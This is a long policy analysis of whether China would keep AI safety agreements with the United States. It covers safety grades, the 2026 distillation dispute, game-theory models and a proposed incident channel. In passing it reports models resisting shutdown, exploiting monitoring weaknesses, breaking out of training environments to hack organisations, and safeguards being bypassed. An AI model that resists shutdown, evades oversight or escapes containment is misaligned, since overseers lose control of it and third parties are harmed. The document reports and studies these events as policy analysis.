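The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices as well as their models. Seven experts, including the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and the American-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June 2026. They graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the results on the American scale, where A is 4.0 and F is 0. These are the overall grades, along with those in two of the areas:

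| Company | Country | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F |
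| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three highest-scoring companies are American-owned, but two of the three Chinese companies scored above Elon Musk's xAI. None of the Chinese companies had published a full safety framework at the time, and the institute thinks their grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek defer to the government on existential safety, a strategy the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity".

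The institute is a campaigning organisation, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. It relies mostly on public information, so a company that tests in secret gets little credit. Z.ai answered its survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The index came out before DeepSeek published its policy, which should raise the company's grade for its safety framework.

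American companies did better partly because they had published more promises. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a red line. Some made pausing depend on what their competitors do. A Chinese reader might reasonably ask why American promises should count as evidence of sincerity if they change when competition gets harder.

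#### Tests from inside China

Chinese organisations now run similar tests. Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in 2025 that covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and says that developers' own assessments are neither standardised nor independently verified. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published risk tests of Chinese and foreign models, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

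In October 2026 a Chinese safety group, Fangcun AI, found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit weaknesses in monitoring, and obey deceptive instructions during long tasks.

A month later Concordia published a fuller test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested.

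DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the company's filters and in 12 percent with them. Stan (2026) adds in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that users can bypass the model's safeguards. Concordia sells advice to AI companies and needs good relations with them, so it may be gentler than an outsider would be. But it published a result unfavourable to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek published its policy about a week later. The tests are a very direct example of the loss-of-control testing that some American researchers want from Chinese companies.

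Even so, this evidence covers only one company and the researchers associated with it. No ministry is known to have ordered the test, and no official is known to have acted on the results.

### What open-weight releases show

Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, is the best case for examining open release. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments' testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

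The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. So the result does not mean that Kimi K3 could bring down a bank. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, and there is no sign that Chinese regulators objected. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. That decision concerned cyber risk and foreign access, so it is weak evidence that Americans fear losing control of AI, but it shows how quickly a government can act on a model that worries it.

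American critics explain why Chinese companies release their models openly without reference to safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint congressional report, calls open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI, and says Chinese companies have begun to make money from that dependence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Both bodies were set up to look for threats from China or elsewhere, but the commercial incentive they describe is clear enough.

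There are also reasonable safety arguments for releasing weights. As long as Chinese models trail the best American ones, defenders have access to stronger tools than attackers who download Chinese models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek argues that openness lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and CAISI's work supports this. American officials could run GLM-5.2 on their own servers without permission from Z.ai, the Chinese company that made it, because Z.ai had published the weights. Even an August 2026 article in Just Security that called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" acknowledged that users can inspect open weights and run them entirely on American hardware. American companies release open-weight models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

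Open release is therefore weak evidence against sincerity while Chinese models are well behind. The evidence becomes stronger as they catch up, because an open model that leads the world in hacking or biology gives attackers new capabilities. If the Chinese government feared such a model, it would need a way to stop its release. Its pre-launch review applies to services offered to the public in China, so it is poorly suited to stopping a company from posting weights on a foreign website.

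### What would change people's minds

A fair sceptic should change their mind if the regulator rejected a model and publicly gave as its reason that the model could help make a pathogen. A less dramatic sign would be a mandatory standard that includes tests for dangerous capabilities. China already has a filing system and provincial testers, so it could add these tests without creating a new agency, though it would need new questions and people qualified to judge the answers.

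A company could also supply the evidence. Suppose DeepSeek built a model that matched the best closed models at hacking, kept its weights private under its own policy, and still kept them private after a rival released a similar model. DeepSeek would lose users to the rival, and an insincere company would be unlikely to accept that for long, so keeping the weights private would show that DeepSeek meant what it wrote. Officials would deserve some credit only if they had backed the decision or made the rival follow the same rule.

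The first test for optimists is DeepSeek's next major release. If its model card lacks the promised account of the risks, the policy was probably for show. It would also be a bad sign if the two mandatory standards contained only content tests, or if the institutions that get MiniMax's restricted tools worked for the military. The worst sign would be a regulator punishing a company for a chatbot's answer about Taiwan while ignoring published evidence that the company's model had sabotaged its own shutdown.

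## Whether past conduct predicts that an agreement would be kept

Even an American who thought well of China's domestic rules might doubt that Beijing would keep a promise to a rival. Those who do usually cite a promise about hacking that Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made in 2015. Staff at American AI laboratories have a more recent reason for doubt. In 2026, their companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of copying American models on a huge scale.

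### The hacking promise of 2015

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers, some of them in the army, stole designs and business plans from American companies to benefit Chinese ones. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers. In the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions.

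On 25 September 2015 Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Xi then made the same promise in his own words, according to the transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (American Presidency Project, 2015). The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with hacking cases. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

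The promise bound only governments, so theft by a private hacker would break it only if officials knowingly helped. It also allowed spying for military or diplomatic purposes, which both countries do. Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

FireEye, an American security company, tried to answer that question in a June 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*. It had tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and had found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks. Active break-ins fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the promise.

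FireEye saw the decline begin in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, which makes it harder to credit the promise with the fall. FireEye pointed to the indictments, the threat of sanctions, public exposure of the hackers, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which put their hacking under tighter central control. Other analysts suspected that the work had moved from soldiers to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled. A company that counts only the break-ins it detects cannot easily tell whether there were fewer thefts or the hackers had become better at avoiding detection.

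American officials later concluded that China had broken the 2015 agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond its bounds. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies and said they had worked with China's state security ministry. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the thefts violated the agreement. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were fighting a tariff war, so China had less American goodwill to lose.

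The case is therefore poor evidence that Xi's promise restrained anyone, but fairly good evidence that pressure did, at least for a while. The promise still had some value. It gave Americans an agreed rule to cite when they accused China, and China never openly renounced it.

At the same news conference, Xi also said, in a remark Americans often quote, that China did not intend to pursue "militarization" of the Nansha Islands, known in English as the Spratlys, in the South China Sea. By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on artificial islands there, and in 2018 American media reported that China had added missiles. Beijing calls these weapons defensive. Xi's statement was easy to abandon because it described an intention and promised nothing that an inspector could check.

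### Hotlines and arms control talks

The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 would work only if someone answered. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) call the record of earlier direct lines between the two countries patchy. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

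The American and Chinese militaries completed an annex on crisis communications in 2015, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). But in February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Beijing later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

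Chinese officers may have nothing to say on such calls until Party leaders have decided on a position. Some Chinese strategists also argue that reliable hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China, because an encounter is less likely to escalate. Calls do sometimes get through. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

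In both failed cases, the Americans had just destroyed something Chinese and wanted to explain themselves. A call about an escaped AI agent might give Chinese officials information they needed, so they would have more reason to answer. But the delay would matter more, because software can spread around the world while officials wait for instructions. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up an alert system, but that the question was whether they would use it effectively.

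American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in years. In July 2024 China suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had not produced an agreement for China to break, but the suspension showed that Beijing will halt talks about a shared danger over a separate dispute. American chip rules could give it a reason to do the same with the AI dialogue.

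### A treaty China has mostly kept

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991 and closed most of its production on schedule, with help from a fund that richer countries pay into. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although the treaty had banned new production worldwide since 2010. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China.

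Beijing sent inspectors and said they had found only small amounts of illegal production. Whatever they found, emissions from the region had fallen back by 2019. As far as anyone knows, the cheats were factories that wanted a cheap ingredient, and the central government acted after foreign scientists published the evidence.

The protocol is a hopeful precedent for AI because it limits a danger that China shares, at some cost to Chinese companies. But it also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Substitutes for the banned chemicals existed, and the fund helped to pay for them. The gas also drifted to instruments in other countries, including South Korea, but air measurements would not reveal a secret training run.

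### The distillation dispute of 2026

Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American companies object when a competitor secretly trains on their models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

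On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects American civilian networks issued a joint warning. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies in Anthropic's complaint. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that the companies hid it by spreading requests across accounts, cloud services and resellers. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). CyberScoop describes the alleged role as tacit encouragement without direction.

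Two days later Anthropic published new allegations against seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), with counts for five of them. The counts cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column gives the daily average for each.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
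| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that SenseTime, the sixth laboratory, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the conversations. The companies mostly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable for training. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

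These counts come only from Anthropic, which is the injured party and supports tighter controls on China. But it has the server records, and Chinese researchers have themselves described using similar methods. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It cites a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's models to produce training material for their own. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

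One of Anthropic's findings makes it harder to believe that the Chinese government directed the operation. The company says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Those requests included surveillance footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, and work on a case system for a Chinese city's police. A government running the operation would surely have kept such material away from an American company.

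#### The commerce ministry's reply

China's commerce ministry replied to the three agencies on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report came out. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis." It called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. It also objected to the American companies' terms of use, which bar customers by region, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. But it also offered to discuss AI through the dialogue the two presidents had agreed on.

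The ministry had made a similar argument in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the second makes the first less convincing.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against distillation where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments.

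Even if all of Anthropic's allegations are true, it is not clear that China broke its 2015 promise not to "knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property. A company that buys a model's answers under a false name violates a contract and may commit fraud, but it is less clear legally whether it also steals intellectual property. The agencies alleged that Beijing was aware of the activity, which may fall short of knowingly supporting it. An AI agreement with the same wording could let a government avoid responsibility for a company's conduct by not asking about it.

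The strongest restraint on distillation so far seems to have been technical. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning in July that sanctions were possible. But Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any company on its main export blacklist over distillation. American companies, however, made their models harder to copy. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that these safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model.

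### What copying says about safety

Laboratory staff might understandably generalise from this conduct. Most will never meet a Chinese diplomat, but some have spent months banning accounts that reappeared under new names, and then heard the Chinese government deny that anything had happened. An engineer who has caught a company using stolen credit cards has a fair reason to doubt its promises. At least three of the accused companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had signed the Chinese AI safety pledge of December 2024.

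The engineer also sees a biased sample, because a security team spends its time on people who break the rules and sees little of the Chinese researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour. People also readily believe a new example of something they already expect, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) places the accusation in a long line of American complaints about Chinese theft.

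Cold War history suggests that stealing technology is a poor predictor of conduct on arms control. Soviet spies stole the design of the American atomic bomb in the 1940s, but Moscow later kept one arms control treaty and broke another. In 1963 it signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect, and it never resumed them. It also joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

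A simple model explains how that can happen. A government that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise when

G < (q × P) + (r × L)

Here G is what the government would gain by secretly breaking the promise, q is the chance of being caught, P is the penalty, r is the extra risk of a disaster, and L is the harm that disaster would do to the government itself. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating on an AI limit would bring a gain of 10 and add 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster with a harm of 100. The disaster term is then 5. With a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 10, the right side is only 7, so the government cheats. If the chance of being caught rises to 60 percent, the right side becomes 11 and the government keeps its word.

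Chinese companies gain a great deal from distilling American models, and neither they nor their government seems to fear the penalty, which is some evidence about the first three terms. Distillation shows almost nothing about the disaster term, because a company that copies Claude does not expect to be harmed by doing so. An official who takes loss of control seriously would give that term more weight, so whether Beijing believes in the danger also affects whether it would keep an agreement.

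Copying sometimes adds to a shared danger. Anthropic says that the safeguards in its models do not carry over to distilled copies. It also says that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of American models, gave up on Anthropic's best public model because of that model's safeguards, and switched to models that Z.ai employees thought were less well protected. If that is accurate, Z.ai treated another company's safety measures as an obstacle, which is much more relevant to an AI safety agreement than the number of exchanges. But this is evidence about only one company. American laboratories are also being sued over copyrighted training data, and few people take that as a sign that they would ignore an escaped model.

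### America's own record

A Chinese official could complain that an American commitment from the 2015 summit did not last. According to the summit's outcome list, the United States would "encourage and facilitate" exports of commercial high technology to China for civilian use. Seven years later, Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to civilian Chinese companies as well as military ones. Americans answer that the chips have military uses and that companies in China share technology with the army. That may justify the change of policy, but the official would still have grounds to complain.

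Obama and Xi also called for full implementation of the nuclear deal with Iran, which their governments had helped to negotiate that summer. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and had left again by early 2026.

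China made the same complaint in June 2026, when the Pentagon added Chinese companies to a list of alleged military firms. The commerce ministry accused Washington of disregarding what the two presidents had agreed in Beijing a month earlier (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Department of War's Inclusion*).

The United States usually leaves agreements openly, often under a withdrawal clause that the other side accepted. China is more often accused of things it denies doing. Leaving openly is more honest and gives the other side time to react, whereas a secret breach can go on for years. But the warning might not help much if the other country had already held back its best models, since it could not recover the lost time.

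The two political systems are unreliable in different ways. An American president cannot bind the next one without the Senate, and even a ratified treaty usually allows withdrawal. China has had the same leader since 2012, and elections are less likely to change its policies, but it has no free press or independent courts that could expose a ministry if it cheated.

### Which promises have held

Neither country has a consistent record of keeping or breaking its promises. Promises have held best when they were narrow, outsiders could check them, and both sides gained from keeping them. The ozone treaty met all three conditions reasonably well. The hacking promise was narrow but hard to check, and Chinese companies stood to gain from breaking it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has lasted, but it probably required little of either side.

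A narrow rule that anyone can check may still fail if one side objects to the activity it protects. In 2015 the American and Chinese militaries agreed on rules for safe encounters in the air. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky approaches to American planes in two years, and released photographs and videos of them. Beijing wanted the American flights near its coast to stop, so it had little interest in making them safer. The approaches became much rarer after Xi and Biden met the following month, which suggests that the leadership could have restrained its pilots earlier.

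A promise to warn the other country about an escaped AI agent would be narrow, and both sides would usually benefit from it. It would be harder to check, because a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident. A limit on the size or speed of AI training would be much more like the hacking promise, because the side that cheated could secretly gain a large advantage. The record gives Americans some reason to expect Beijing to cheat on such a limit, and Chinese planners have about as much reason to expect a later American president to abandon it.

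## What cooperation is possible without trust

Two governments that expect each other to cheat can still make an agreement if the other's cheating would do each little harm. The more each would lose by keeping its word while the other cheats, the more trust they need. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones.

### When restraint pays

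Suppose two countries each choose between holding back their most dangerous AI work and racing ahead. The table shows how one of them fares, where higher numbers are better.

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | −6 |
| This side races | 2 | 0 |

Mutual restraint is best because it lowers the danger for everyone. A country that races alone gets a lead but may still lose control of its own systems, so its payoff is only 2. Holding back alone is the worst result because it gives the rival the lead and leaves the danger in place.

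If p is the chance that the other side restrains, restraint is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2p, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. An American who thinks China is 60 percent likely to restrain should therefore race, even though he would prefer that both sides restrain.

Verification can change his decision without changing his opinion of China. If inspectors notice cheating early, the country that held back can resume before it falls far behind. If this cuts the loss from −6 to −1, the threshold for p drops from 0.75 to about 0.33, and the same American should now hold back.

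Both thresholds follow from one rule. Restraint pays when

p > L / (L + G)

Here L is what a country loses by showing restraint when the other side does not, and G is what it gains by showing restraint when the other side does too. In the table, G is 4 − 2 = 2, and L is 6 without verification and 1 with it.

Weak inspections help only modestly. Suppose a country that catches its rival cheating in time ends up at 0, as if both had raced from the start. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the average loss falls to 3 and the threshold falls only to 0.6. To reduce the loss to 1, they would have to catch cheating in five out of six cases.

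By the same rule, small favours require very little trust. If warning a rival about an escaped model brings a loss of 0.1 when the rival never returns the favour and a gain of 0.5 when it does, the warning is worth sending at any p above about 0.17.

### How evidence moves the estimate

Suppose the American initially sees a 30 percent chance that China is sincere, and assumes that a sincere government would show restraint while an insincere one would not. China then makes a statement that 90 percent of sincere governments and 80 percent of insincere ones would make. Out of 100 governments, 30 would be sincere and 27 of those would make the statement, as would 56 of the 70 insincere ones. Of the 83 that make the statement, 27 are sincere, so his estimate rises only from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

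An act that requires a sacrifice is much stronger evidence of sincerity. Suppose 30 of 100 governments are sincere, and 60 percent of the sincere ones and 10 percent of the insincere ones would act. Then 18 of the 25 that act are sincere, so the estimated probability of sincerity rises from 0.30 to 0.72. If a government declines to act, the estimate falls only to 0.16, because many sincere governments would also decline.

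Even 0.72 is slightly too low for restraint without verification, but it is more than enough with good verification. The statement leaves the American about where he started, just short of even the lower threshold for restraint with good verification.

Letting inspectors into a leading laboratory could help in both ways. It reduces what the other side would lose, and a government planning to cheat would try to avoid it.

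### What the example leaves out

A sincere government may not hold back, because it may fear falling behind more than it fears AI. If 80 percent of sincere governments and 10 percent of insincere ones would hold back, seeing a government do so would raise p, the probability that it is sincere, to only about 0.60.

China is also making this calculation. If it sincerely wanted to cooperate but put the chance of American restraint at 0.3, it would race, and Americans would then take its racing as proof of insincerity. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. When Bessent said in September that the Chinese would not pause, he also gave them a reason to expect that the United States would keep going.

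The most important assumption is that winning the race is worth less than mutual safety. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 2, restraint would not be the better choice at any value of p. Even inspections that removed the whole loss from restraining alone wouldn't help, because each country would still prefer to cheat. An agreement would then have to punish cheating heavily enough to make the lead less attractive. Some of the disagreement between American hawks and their critics is probably about the value of racing alone, which evidence about Chinese sincerity couldn't settle.

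The example also treats restraint as a single decision by a single government. Real governments can hold back for a month, see what the other side does and then decide again, which limits how much they can lose. They also have to control their companies and worry about third countries.

### Two studies of where rivals could work together

Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, a group that supports dialogue among AI scientists, is a lead author of two 2025 papers on suitable subjects for cooperation. In the first, he and his co-authors looked for work that would do little harm if a partner proved untrustworthy. In the second, they looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree.

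*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, examined four kinds of work chosen because international cooperation on them had already begun or had prominent supporters. It assessed how much each could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

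| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

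Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They rank as the safest form of cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know, though a country can still shape a standard to favor its own companies.

Research on verification is nearly as safe, since an inspector usually checks a claim that the developer has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a partner hides a flaw in the verification system and uses it to cheat while still passing inspections. To counter this, they propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

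Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are riskier. Testers have to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also make it more useful. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking also draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. Shared infrastructure has the broadest uses, since a computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model.

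These ratings are the judgement of the 22 researchers, and they cover only the risks of cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits, so cooperating on a subject rated very safe could still be useless.

In their data on joint papers, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. The data classify authors by the country of their institution and leave out 2023 and 2024, for which records were incomplete, so they can't show whether the distrust of recent years has reduced joint work. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers had increasingly few chances to engage directly.

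#### What the two countries say at home

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, standards and company reports. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This also makes their evidence harder to dismiss as written to impress foreigners.

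In a comparison of 430 passages, sorted by risk and by type of policy, the overlap between the countries was rated strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users who know too little about the AI they are dealing with. It was rated moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, model testing and registration, and weak on privacy, legal liability and control of inputs such as data and computing power.

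Agreement was strongest on qualities any buyer would want in a product. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of these risks in the United States. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the mention.

They recommend choosing a setting to suit each subject. Officials would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would deal with reliability, an industry group would work on labels for AI-made content, and unofficial meetings would explore newer ideas, such as rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power.

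The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded. Two researchers graded each case of overlap and settled differences by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they had agreed. They also note that subjects with common ground are not necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss.

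The papers seem to conflict over testing, which the first rates as fairly risky and the second recommends to officials. Negotiators could get around this by agreeing on what a model must not be able to do while keeping their test methods private. Both governments could promise to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, for example, without sharing the questions.

### The incident channel

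The most concrete form of cooperation so far is a channel for serious AI incidents, which Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents grave enough to be national security events. The American side kept chip controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

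Within a week both governments had confirmed the plan. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other. He also expected the two sides to use the wider dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

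Most of the channel's design is still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. China's public summary of the dialogue does not mention Bessent's work on testing. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

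#### Which incidents count

The incidents of summer 2026 show why a threshold is hard to set. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), by Dylan Welch, lists several. In July, a swarm of OpenAI models that had broken out of its training environment hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and China's Moonshot also exceeded the limits of their tests.

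A rule that covered only harm to the other country might have excluded all of these cases, while one that covered every escape from a test environment would have included most of them. Under the broader rule, the American side would have done most of the reporting. That could make Washington reluctant to accept it, even though American officials proposed the channel.

A narrow rule can also exclude help that the other country might have given. Xiao mentions that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face.

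Bucknall and colleagues rate a common definition of an incident as one of the safest protocols to develop together. They suggest it should specify the type and size of incident, what information to share, and with whom. The two governments could work on this without revealing anything about their best models.

#### Who answers, and what happens next

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies and universities know the most about frontier AI, but only governments can manage an international crisis. An engineer might recognise an escaped agent immediately but have no authority to call Beijing, and the official who does might not understand the engineer's description. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later.

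The contacts may have little time to act. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that participants in an unofficial dialogue warned of such a case. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, they said, leaders could have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

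In such a case the sender would want to say that the agent was its own, that nobody had ordered the attack, and that it was trying to stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Requiring the sender to hand over the details needed to block the agent would make the message more credible, because a real attacker would have to ruin its own operation to comply.

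#### The nuclear precedent

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses a precedent that people often raise, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers are open day and night, and other agreements determine what they send. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The staff therefore don't have to decide during a crisis whether an event is worth reporting.

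Routine messages also keep the line working. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before something goes wrong. AI accidents are unpredictable, but the two governments could send weekly test messages and rehearse their response to a fictional incident a few times a year.

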